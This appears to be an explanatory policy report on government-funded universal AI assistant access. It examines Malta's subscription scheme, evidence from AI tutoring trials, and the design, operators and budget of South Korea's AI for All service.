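# Publicly Funded Universal AI Access: Who Pays, How Good It Is and Whose Values It Serves

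## What is publicly funded universal AI access?

Publicly funded universal AI access is a policy under which a government pays for every resident to have an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot or agent that answers questions and carries out tasks. Malta began the first such national programme on 16 May 2026, and South Korea plans to open a free service on 15 December. Governments have not yet settled what the entitlement includes, and the schemes reported as "free AI for all" have little in common.

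### Malta's AI for All

Clyde Caruana, Malta's finance minister, announced the scheme in his October 2025 budget speech. He promised free lessons followed by a subscription to an AI service, and BusinessNow.mt reported that he named OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as candidates. When the scheme launched seven months later, participants could choose either ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version of ChatGPT, or Microsoft 365 Personal, an office software subscription that includes Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

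The programme is open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over, according to the Government of Malta's launch press release, *Malta first in the world* (2026). Participants log in with their national electronic identity and take an online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English. The course has three parts, on the fundamentals of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning, each with an assessment. Those who pass all three receive a certificate and an email that unlocks one of the two subscriptions for a year. The University of Malta wrote the course, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the state body that regulates and promotes digital technology, distributes the subscriptions. Maltese citizens living abroad can also take part (OpenAI, 2026).

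Kenneth Brincat, who heads the MDIA, described the subscription as a carrot to get people through the lessons. In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, an interview from soon after the launch, he also said the government had not decided whether to fund a second year. On that account, the scheme is mainly a training programme, and people who skip the course don't get the subscription. The free year ends in May 2027 for the first people to finish the course. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* lists three possible outcomes: the state renews the funding, residents start paying about $240 a year themselves, or they go back to the free version, which was already available to them.

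Uptake has been quick for a government course but low for a universal service. Some 6,000 people signed up in the first 48 hours. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that after seven weeks more than 29,000 had started the course and 15,839 had finished and received a subscription (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme*, 2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished. Emerging Europe puts the number of residents at roughly 574,000, so about one in eighteen had completed the course after nearly six months (the share among those old enough to enrol is a little higher). GovInsider reports that 46.5 per cent of the population already used generative AI before the scheme began, so most existing users had not received the free subscription. Schembri's figures do not separate existing users from newcomers,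 so it is hard to tell whether the scheme has brought AI to people who lacked it.

The price of the OpenAI agreement is secret. Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked Schembri to present the agreement to parliament. Schembri refused on 3 November, saying its contents were commercially sensitive, and offered to show it to Carabott confidentially instead. His answer did not include the value of the deal, the Maltese newspaper Illum reported in *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

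The press figure of about $130 million comes from multiplying the American list price of $20 a month by Malta's whole population for a year. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) gives it only as a nominal retail value and presumes a deep discount. The figure is also a poor guide to the bill so far. At the European list price of €23 a month, which heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free* gives for ChatGPT Plus, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about €8.8 million for the year. This estimate assumes that Malta pays for each subscription it hands out rather than a flat fee, which outsiders cannot check because the contract is secret.

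### Three tests for the entitlement

Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, said in July 2026 that AI should count as a basic right rather than a luxury (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). To provide such a right, a scheme has to give everyone access to a general-purpose assistant and pay for it with public money. Many schemes that resemble Malta's don't meet one of these conditions.

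Openness means that a resident can claim the assistant whatever their job, school or income. Discounts for government staff don't meet this test. In December 2026 California agreed terms with OpenAI under which state agencies pay no per-user fee for ChatGPT and half price for usage, months after a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) describes both deals. The licences go to agencies, so they don't give an assistant to Californians who work elsewhere. Schemes for schools, such as Claude for Iceland's teachers and OpenAI's work with Greek secondary schools, also fail the test. A minimum age or an identity check is compatible with openness, since almost every public service has one. Malta's compulsory two-hour course is harder to judge. It is a small burden for a confident reader with a laptop but a large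 one for someone who has neither, the person a universal scheme exists to reach. The MDIA seems to have seen the problem, because before the launch it trained older parishioners to sit with their neighbours in church halls and take them through the lessons.

The free versions that companies already offer don't meet the test of public payment. A company can add advertising, reduce the usage allowance or end the offer, and its users have no claim against it. Taxes or a charge that the state imposes on an industry can fund a public entitlement. It is unclear how far the public funds Malta's scheme, because nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of the cost the public pays and how much OpenAI and Microsoft absorb to win customers.

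A general-purpose assistant must take whatever the user brings, such as a landlord's letter, a child's homework or a question about an election. Many governments run narrower chatbots that explain how to renew a passport or claim a benefit. The Malta Independent's *New servizz.gov portal aims to make government services simpler* (2026) describes a separate Maltese project of this type, a redesigned portal for government services. Such tools may be useful, but they only make it easier to deal with the government. They also avoid most of the difficult questions about values, since people rarely disagree about procedures such as renewing a passport.

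### What happens when a resident asks a question

An AI assistant has several parts, which different organisations may control. The central part is the model, the trained system that produces the answers. Its developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of text, then trains it further to be helpful and to refuse some requests. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Because every token takes computing work, developers charge businesses by the token and limit how much subscribers on a flat monthly fee can use. A government that promises everyone an assistant is therefore committing to supply a very large number of tokens.

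The operator is the organisation that runs the assistant for the public. It need not have trained the model. A telephone company, for example, could run an assistant on a model licensed from someone else. Before the user types anything, the operator gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt. It might instruct the model to reply in Maltese, use a particular name, or avoid recommending a political party. The user normally does not see these instructions.

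A refusal is a reply in which an assistant declines to answer all or part of a request. It can stem from the developer's training, the operator's system prompt, or a separate filter that blocks certain words or topics. A resident who asks a state-funded assistant about a corruption case and gets a polite refusal cannot tell from the reply whether a foreign developer, the operator or a minister's office is responsible. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT Plus and operates the assistant. Malta's agreement is unpublished, so the public does not know whether the government obtained any say over the training or operation.

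### Four forms of provision

Malta's method, buying subscriptions from a company, is the quickest. The country went from a budget speech to a working programme in seven months, with a product that was already among the best on sale. But this method makes the country dependent on its supplier. Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compared the deal to the way cloud providers hand out credits until customers find it hard to leave. The government could keep the course while changing what it buys, since the University of Malta owns the teaching side and residents already choose between two products. Emerging Europe therefore goes too far when it concludes that Malta could not easily move its citizens to a competitor without dismantling the programme. Users' habits are harder to change, because people who have spent a year with one assistant have their past conversations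 there and know its quirks. OpenAI has an obvious interest in what they do when the free year ends.

A government can instead pay private operators to run a free service to its specification. South Korea has chosen this form and requires bidders to rely partly on domestic models (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). Because the state writes the tender, it can demand things that an ordinary subscriber cannot, such as a minimum allowance or a record of complaints. It also gains influence over the assistant that a customer lacks, which it can use for good or bad ends.

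The third form is a public model that a university or state laboratory trains with public money, such as Switzerland's Apertus. This form gives the public the most control over how the model behaves, but training is slow and expensive, and the best commercial models improve every few months. Turning the model into a service also requires someone to pay for the computers that run it for millions of people a day, build an app that people want to use, and fix it when it breaks.

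Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a fourth possibility, "universal basic compute", on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Compute is the processing capacity on which models run. Instead of money, as under universal basic income, everyone would receive a share of a future model's capacity to use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. In practice, the share might be a monthly budget of tokens that the holder could use on any assistant. This form gives individuals the most choice and the state the least influence over answers. But people short of money would have the strongest reason to sell their shares, so a scheme meant to spread the use of AI could concentrate it among those who can afford to buy more. OpenAI, which sells compute, could also benefit from such a scheme. The proposal remains an idea, with no detailed account of who would pay for the capacity or how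 large each person's share would be.

### The British discussion and the countries that followed

A year before Malta adopted the Maltese form, Altman and Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, discussed a deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents, according to two people who knew of their meeting in San Francisco and spoke to *The Guardian*. Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, relayed the newspaper's report that the deal would have cost up to £2 billion and that Kyle never really took the idea seriously. A government spokesman said "We don't recognise these claims." In July 2025, Britain did sign a non-binding agreement on using OpenAI's technology in public services, but that agreement fails the test of openness.

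Spread over 68 million people, £2 billion comes to about £29 each. Emerging Europe calculates that a year of ChatGPT Plus for the same population would cost more than £10 billion at retail prices. If the £2 billion was for one year, which is unclear from the reports, OpenAI was either offering a discount of about 80 per cent or counting on most people never using the subscription.

Since Malta's launch, two Asian governments besides South Korea's have begun offering subscriptions. Singapore gives six months of a premium AI tool to citizens aged 18 and over who take an approved course ending on or after 16 September 2026, according to Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*. This is the closest copy of Malta's design, but it lasts half as long and has narrower eligibility, since roughly four in ten people who live in Singapore are not citizens. Malaysia's prime minister,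 Anwar Ibrahim, promoted free subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 in July, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). In October the government promised another 100,000 after a response that Abd. Halim (2026) called encouraging in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*. Because it has a quota and an upper age limit, the Malaysian scheme is a youth programme rather than a universal one.

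### Three precedents

OpenAI compares its product to electricity, and George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads its work with governments, calls intelligence "a national utility". The comparison is good marketing, but it also gives us useful evidence to draw on, because governments have spent a century extending services to people the market reached late or not at all.

Telephone service has the longest record on who should pay. Many countries run universal service funds, which collect money from telecommunications companies to subsidise lines for poor households and remote places. The funds' accounts show who ultimately pays the charge and how much of the money reaches the people it is meant for. The rural electricity cooperatives that American farmers formed from the 1930s, with federal loans, are evidence on whether users can own a service instead of renting it from a distant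 company.

The history of electricity and telephone service offers no guidance on what an assistant says, because an assistant writes its own answers. A kilowatt-hour is the same in every house, and a telephone company carries its callers' opinions without adding any. When a resident asks an assistant whether a war is just or a tax is fair, the answer will lean one way, lean the other, or decline to engage, and someone using public money will have chosen that response.

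Public broadcasting is the precedent for that problem. Governments have long paid for organisations that choose what to tell the nation, and they have tried many ways to stop ministers from controlling the content. Some of those methods worked for decades, and others failed within weeks of an election. But a broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone, so a rival, a regulator or a viewer can replay it and complain, whereas an assistant writes a different answer for each person in private, and people tell it about their debts and illnesses. We can therefore learn a good deal from broadcasting about who should appoint the people in charge and control their budget, but much less about how to check millions of private conversations.

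## Why should the public pay when basic chatbots are free?

The argument for a public entitlement assumes that people without AI now lose out at work, in learning and in dealing with the state; that the market leaves some people with no assistant, or with a worse one than others have; and that a government can close the gap at a reasonable cost. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can already use a basic version of ChatGPT or Gemini for free, so the argument depends on what a public scheme would add.

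People use chatbots for things that matter. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 49 per cent used chatbots. Among employed adults, 38 per cent used them for work, and a fifth of all adults used them for medical advice. About six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive. The survey didn't measure how much non-users lose, and someone who writes one formal letter a year may lose very little.

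Dealing with the state is a special case, because a government's own decisions can put people without AI at a disadvantage. South Korea plans AI agents that find public services for citizens and help them apply. If those agents become the easiest way to claim a benefit, people who can't use one will be worse off. But a government could meet that need with a narrow chatbot, without providing a general-purpose assistant for everyone.

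### Who goes without, and why

Gottfried and colleagues report that 66 per cent of upper-income American adults use chatbots, compared with 41 per cent of lower-income adults. The difference by age is larger, from 66 per cent of adults under 30 to 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

Europe has a similar pattern. In 2025 a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The share was 64 per cent among those aged 16 to 24 and 7 per cent among those aged 65 to 74. It was 49 per cent for people with a high level of education and 22 per cent for those with little or none. The second group includes teenagers still at school, so the figure for older people with little schooling is probably lower. Denmark had the highest rate in the EU, at 48 per cent, and Romania the lowest,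 at 18 per cent. The first national scheme began in Malta, which was just behind Denmark and so had less need of it than most EU countries.

The price of a chatbot can't explain much of this, because basic versions are free in both Copenhagen and Bucharest. The cost of devices and connections may explain some of it, but non-users mostly give other reasons. When Eurostat asked for their main reason, 64 per cent said they had no need, 14 per cent were not sure how to use the tools, 9 per cent did not know about them and 7 per cent were worried about privacy or security. In Pew's American survey, 60 per cent of non-users called lack of interest a major reason, 54 per cent privacy, 45 per cent inaccurate answers and 29 per cent not knowing how to use the tools. Pew did not ask about price, so its results don't rule price out. Two-thirds of the non-users in that survey thought they were unlikely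 to start within a year.

"No need" is an ambiguous answer, though, because someone who has never seen an assistant explain a tax letter can't easily judge whether it would help. Figures from Spain's statistics office, INE, support this interpretation. Among non-users who had not completed primary school, 58.9 per cent did not know how to use the tools and 43.8 per cent did not know they existed. A free subscription would do little for these people unless someone showed them what it is for. Malta's compulsory course provides some of this help, but only to residents who hear about the scheme and enrol.

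Language and reading can also keep people out. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a maths tutor called Goblins that an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 pupils. It could converse aloud in English, Spanish and six other languages, and it appeared to reach English learners and pupils with disabilities, who often don't engage with such software. Distrust may be harder to overcome. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67 per cent have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. Although that last question was about regulation, a government's name on an assistant could plausibly put off some of the people the scheme is most meant to reach.

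### What a paid plan adds

The market may still fail people by leaving them with a worse assistant. Companies separate their plans mainly by usage caps and credits and show ads to free users, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers*. Paying customers also get more advanced features. OpenAI has added a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, at $8 a month.

Very few American households pay for AI subscriptions. Michigan Public (2026) puts the share paying in February at about 3 per cent, based on Bank of America's records, and CBS News puts it at about 2 per cent, based on PNC Bank's. Consumer Edge found that between 2.4 and 3.7 per cent of consumers paid in every income group up to $150,000, and even above that only about 5 per cent did. These figures leave out subscriptions provided by employers and universities. The important divide may therefore be between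 people who get a good assistant through their job or college and people who are retired, unemployed or in work that doesn't provide one.

The low spending suggests that most people find the free versions good enough. If they are right, a government that buys everyone a premium plan is paying for something its residents would not buy themselves. But they may be wrong. In an Anthropic study described by The Decoder, stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people using weaker models didn't notice their disadvantage. Anthropic sells strong models, so it has an interest in this result. If the result holds more widely, though, people may be content with a free assistant that serves them poorly. This is a better argument for public money than the raw gap in use, but a scheme built on a weak model would not solve the problem.

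### Trials of AI tutors

The best evidence on what happens when an institution gives people an AI assistant comes from education. Several randomised trials reported results in 2026. They expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers chose half of the classrooms at random to use Gemini's Guided Learning, a feature that leads a pupil through a problem with questions. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. In the Gemini classrooms, they set the goals of each lesson, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. After eight weeks, pupils in those classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other classrooms, enough to move a pupil from the middle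 of the group to the 60th percentile. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google tested its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

The stronger pupils gained most. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior ability, which implies that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. A tutor like this raises the average but widens the gap that an entitlement is meant to close.

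*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during remedial sessions they already had to attend. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the website's founder, prefers the estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Both estimates are close to the gains from the website without AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

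The University of Maryland tested its own assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave the assistant to the classes of a randomly chosen half of the instructors. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the estimate was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

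The assistant itself is unlikely to have caused this. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used it, and about 40 per cent of those had a single session. To pull the average down by 0.29 standard deviations, each user would have had to lose almost two. Differences between the two small groups of instructors seem at least as likely an explanation. The low usage is good evidence that many people ignore an assistant that an institution simply switches on, but the trial gives little reason to think that AI tutors harm students.

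A larger university trial found the opposite effect. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, such as role-playing exercises and coaches that ask questions. Scores, mostly from supervised exams taken without AI, rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Maryland's instructors could also adapt their assistant, but only two finished the term with its tutoring mode switched on.

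Use was heaviest where teachers built lessons around the assistant. In Sierra Leone 69 per cent of pupils completed the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. A scheme that only hands out accounts looks more like Maryland's and is likely to see similarly low use. Access alone can sometimes help. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a laboratory experiment in which university students with unrestricted use of an AI tutor learned more than those with only a textbook. But they were in a 25-minute session, preparing for an exam with money at stake, a motive that a pupil in a remedial class may lack.

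The trials studied pupils, so we should be careful about applying their results to a whole population. An adult who needs to answer a landlord's letter already has a reason to open the assistant, and usually wants it to write the reply rather than teach letter writing. The trials are therefore stronger evidence against promises about education than against the entitlement as a whole.

### Independence and the claim of a right

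Some supporters of public provision have reasons that do not depend on a gap in access. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) presents the Korean scheme as an industrial bet. If it works, South Korea would join the United States and China among the few countries that control their own AI, and it would use domestic models for a technology that will affect its economy and national security. This argument would hold even if every Korean already had an excellent American chatbot, because a foreign company can raise its prices or leave, and it answers to another government.

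In that plan, the entitlement is meant to give domestic models many users. A government could instead fund the models directly, without giving everyone an account, so the argument for accounts holds only if people use the Korean service instead of the free foreign ones. They may not if it is noticeably worse. Independence is a reason against the scheme for a country that buys subscriptions abroad, as Malta does.

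Kim Yong-beom, the presidential aide who called AI access a basic right, based his case on fairness. Bahk reports his argument that AI will increasingly determine people's chances in education and work, and that the state must make sure nobody is left out. He also distinguished a guaranteed minimum of computing from welfare payments: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce."

A clear advantage of treating access as a right is that people who are content with a free chatbot today would still have an assistant if the company withdrew it. Non-users' lack of interest doesn't refute the case for a right, since people can hold a right without exercising it. But a right needs a stronger basis than a subsidy does, and Kim's argument for one rests on a forecast. We have very little experience of what happens to adults who go without a chatbot, compared with our long experience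 of what happens to children who miss school. Haggard adds that a government can decide to provide access, but what people gain depends on how AI affects their work and on the decisions others make about them.

Kim made the statement in a Facebook post, and it gives no one an enforceable right. The science ministry's rule is more concrete. The companies the ministry selects must keep essential functions free even after the state-funded computing runs out. But they may charge for premium features, so the scheme would still have a gap between basic and better assistants.

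### Objections to paying

Much of the money in a universal scheme goes to people who already have an AI assistant. Supporters can reply that means tests cost money and deter some of those who qualify, and that residents gain something when they move from a capped free plan to a paid one. This argument is reasonable if the service is cheap but weak if it is expensive. Telephone subsidies raise a related problem because they can go to people who would have bought the service anyway. Few households pay for AI, so a scheme would mostly replace free use rather than private spending.

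A free state-backed service could also harm private competitors. Kim responds that the state should help the market over barriers and "then step back", leaving companies to build and sell AI. This protects the industry as a whole but does much less for companies the government doesn't select, which must compete with rivals that have free computing and official backing.

Some critics worry that people will come to depend on the assistant. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, lists dependence among the concerns, though she expects substantial benefits from well-designed tools. Oreopoulos and Low cite supporting evidence from a trial in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse in exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. So design can reduce dependence,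 but an assistant that withholds answers would irritate most adults, who could go back to a commercial one.

The hardest objection to answer is that the money would do more good elsewhere. The Tennessee AI tutoring programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars for average gains of around 0.3 standard deviations. But the ordinary practice website seems to have produced most of the Tennessee gains, and a year of ChatGPT Plus costs €276 at the European list price. Someone who doesn't know how to use a chatbot would probably gain more from a few hours with a patient teacher and the free version than from the subscription. A government could therefore spend first on teaching, and buy paid plans only for residents who then reach the limits of the free ones.

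## How does South Korea's AI for All work?

In South Korea the government supplies money and computing power, and three groups of Korean companies each build and run their own assistant service. Residents will be able to use any of the three. The science ministry confirmed on 2 December that all three will open on 15 December under the shared brand AI for All, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). The scheme has rules, operators and a budget, but the general public has not used it yet.

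### From the call to the launch

On 13 July 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT invited bids for a general-purpose chatbot that anyone in the country could use free and without limits, and an agent to find public services and apply for them. The government's two aims are to narrow the digital divide and reduce reliance on foreign services, according to Koh (2026) in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. The programme runs through 2030, Stan reports.

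Operators must use Korean models for at least 50 per cent of the service, and models from other Korean companies for at least 30 per cent, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. The 30 per cent rule stops a large company from using the scheme only to promote its own model, and brings business to smaller developers such as Upstage and Motif Technologies. The 50 per cent rule would allow an operator to run up to half of its service on foreign models, which is looser than the talk of a national AI suggests. It is also unclear how the ministry will measure these shares, and counting users, answers or tokens could give different results.

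Six groups applied. The judges gave up to 50 points for accessibility and the plan for attracting users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for the contribution to Korea's AI industry. On 28 August the ministry chose the groups led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the country's dominant messaging app, KakaoTalk. It kept the scores secret at the applicants' request, though an official later said the three winners had nearly equal scores. The weight given to accessibility and attracting users helped companies that already had tens of millions of customers. That priority is sensible if the hardest part is getting people to use an assistant at all, but a group with a better assistant and fewer customers could have lost because of it.

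Naver, Korea's largest mobile platform company, did not apply. The tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models reportedly deterred it (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Naver already offers free AI on its own platforms, so the state-backed services will compete with Naver as well as ChatGPT and Gemini.

The ministry had planned to begin testing in late September. The closed beta, a trial restricted to invited users, started on 16 October, and the first testers came from the member companies and public bodies, according to 유 (2026), in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. These testers are convenient, but they poorly represent people such as a retired farmer who has never used a chatbot. Testing was still going on at the start of December. The launch date is only five months after the call for bids and less than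 four months after the choice of operators.

### What the three services offer

The groups named their models in August and their services in December. The service names come from *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026).

| Lead company | Service | Main ways to reach it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A-dot All | Phone call, text message, app | Mainly its own A.X K2, with Solar Open 2, Motif 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 |
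| Kakao | Toktok Baksa | KakaoTalk, phone call | Its own Kanana, with LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | Ieum Cube | App, the Daum web portal, television | Mainly its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, with Solar Pro 4 and Motif 3 |

SK Telecom's service is the most clearly designed for people who don't use apps. Residents can call or text it. The company also plans to let users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate, and to add a health assistant that explains check-up results in plain words and reminds users when their next test is due. Later versions should make phone calls and reservations for them.

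Kakao puts its assistant inside KakaoTalk, so people can use it without installing or joining anything new. They talk to a character called Boksimi, which answers questions and helps with applications. LG Uplus, a telephone company in Kakao's group, is providing a phone service for people who would rather call. The group also includes Seoul National University Hospital and Shinhan Bank. It plans specialised agents for fields such as medicine, finance and tax.

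KT is adding the same assistant to several services that people already use, including Daum and KT's own television service. Its partners include a property site, a fashion retailer and the national educational broadcaster. Together, their services have more than 60 million users, which exceeds South Korea's population, so many people must be counted more than once. If users consent, the assistant will remember their interests, appointments and unfinished tasks. The first version will focus on everyday questions, such as those about the weather and share prices, according to 안 (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*.

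Access by phone and text means an older person can get help without a smartphone, an app or a password. It does less for people who see no need for an assistant. The scheme has no equivalent of Malta's course, although President Lee Jae-myung has suggested rewarding people who study with the service.

The three services share some of their models. SK Telecom and KT both use Motif 3 and versions of Upstage's Solar, while SK Telecom and Kakao both use K-EXAONE 2.0. A resident who dislikes an answer from one service could therefore get a similar answer from another that uses the same model. The 30 per cent rule makes this overlap more likely, since only a few Korean companies have a model good enough to share.

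### Agents in 2027

The services will begin mainly as chatbots. According to 吳 (2026), in *南韓推全民免費公共AI 串聯行政服務搶攻數位轉型*, the operators plan to add personal agents in 2027 that can complete longer tasks, such as booking a seat on the KTX high-speed railway or guiding a user through an official procedure. Some links to government systems should be ready sooner. The science ministry, the interior ministry and 27 other public bodies plan 46 public AI services, 31 this year and 15 next year, including tax advice, patent searches, electronic certificates and a service to identify children and teenagers in crisis.

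Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet on 1 December that the finished version might not arrive until 2027. He also said the service would detect where users are and offer them relevant services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). An agent with a person's location, health record and tax details could save them a lot of form-filling. It would also hold far more information about them than a chatbot that answers a question without storing it.

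### The budget and the cost per head

This year the government is giving the three groups the use of 512 Nvidia B200 chips in total. It has proposed a budget of 250 billion won for 2027. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, explained the breakdown at a press briefing on 4 September, recorded by 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토" [일문일답]*. About 170 billion won would go to computing, based on the cost of renting some 2,000 B200 chips for the year. The three groups would get 10 billion won each to run their systems, keep them stable and work with partner companies. The remaining 50 billion won would go to expanding the range of agents.

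The National Assembly passed the national budget on 2 December after cutting 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and adding 10.3 trillion (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The final amount for AI for All may therefore differ from 250 billion won.

The year's budget of 250 billion won comes to about 4,900 won for each of South Korea's roughly 51 million residents. Most residents won't use the service, though, so cost per user is more informative. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT each aim for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If all three succeed and nobody uses more than one service, the budget would be about 16,700 won per user. At 1,400 to 1,500 won to the dollar, that is $11 or $12 for the year, less than one month of ChatGPT Plus at its American list price of $20.

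South Korea's budget per user is about a twentieth of the price of ChatGPT Plus, but the two figures cover different things. A list price has to cover the developer's research, marketing and any profit, as well as the computing. The 250 billion won covers only part of the cost of running the Korean services, and the companies must pay the rest. It also leaves out most of the cost of the models. The ministry's 2027 plan has a separate 5.6 trillion won for advanced models and technology, more than 22 times the AI for All budget, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Much of that would be spent even without AI for All, so not all of it should be added to the cost per user, but the assistants do depend on earlier public spending of the same kind.

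The users also differ, since a monthly user may have asked only one question, while someone who pays $20 a month probably uses the assistant a lot. The quality may not be equal either, although Bae puts it at about 90 per cent of the quality of paid foreign services. The average cost per user could fall to 12,500 won if SK Telecom reached the 10 million or so monthly users it hopes for in 2027 and the other two groups had 5 million each. If the three groups attracted only 5 million between them and the government still spent the whole budget, the average would rise to 50,000 won.

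The targets are very ambitious. A launch on 15 December leaves about two weeks to reach 15 million monthly users by the end of the year. According to 김's August article, about 23 million Koreans already use generative AI, and 21 million of them use free versions of foreign services. To meet their targets with existing users alone, the groups would have to attract about two-thirds of those 23 million. Kakao has the best chance of an early surge because it can show a button to nearly everyone in the country, but anyone who presses it once out of curiosity would count as a monthly user.

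### What funding by use rewards

Kim Kyung-man said the ministry would probably divide the computing money according to use. It expects to know by about March 2027 which services people are using and how actively. A group with more subscribers and activity could then receive more of the 170 billion won.

This has an advantage over giving each group a third, because chips go where people need them and the state doesn't pay for machines that sit idle behind an unpopular assistant. Operators also have less scope to profit from inflated use, because the extra support covers the computing that the extra use consumes. But they still have a reason to push for more use, because a company can later sell premium features to a large base of habitual users.

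The effect depends on how the ministry measures use. If it counts people, operators can gain support most easily by recruiting those who are easy to reach, mostly people who already use chatbots. A pensioner who phones twice a month might take more work to recruit than a student who would have used ChatGPT anyway, and would count for no more. If the ministry counts messages or time, an operator earns less support when its assistant settles a question in one reply than when it keeps the conversation going. Counting tokens or chip hours would penalise an operator that gave the same answers with less computing.

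A small early lead could also grow. The group with the most users in March would get more computing power, which it could use for faster replies or a larger model, and these would attract more users. The third-place group would have less computing power to catch up with. Residents would lose some of the choice the ministry created by appointing three operators, and those who preferred the smallest service would see it get worse. The allocation Kim Kyung-man described gives the groups a stronger reason to compete, although he said the government wanted them to cooperate and grow together.

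The ministry could correct for much of this by giving extra weight to users who are old, disabled or new to AI, and by counting completed tasks instead of messages. It could also reserve some computing capacity for each group, regardless of its share. These measures would not be unusual for a programme meant to reach people the market has missed. In its September description, the ministry mentioned only subscribers and activity.

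### The president's doubts and the data dividend

President Lee made AI for All one of his main campaign promises. But two weeks before the launch, just after Bae had presented free access as the service's main advantage, Lee told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of giving it away. He doubted that people used to foreign assistants would switch to a Korean one without a clear reason, and said the project must not fail.

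*李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) reports that Lee opposed a free service because people undervalue what they get for free. He thought users should pay something, even if they get it all back. The refund might come as local currency, a voucher for shops in their area. He also objected that companies have no reason to try hard if the government keeps paying them a fixed amount. He suggested giving residents coupons to spend on the service they prefer, so that the operators would have to compete for the money.

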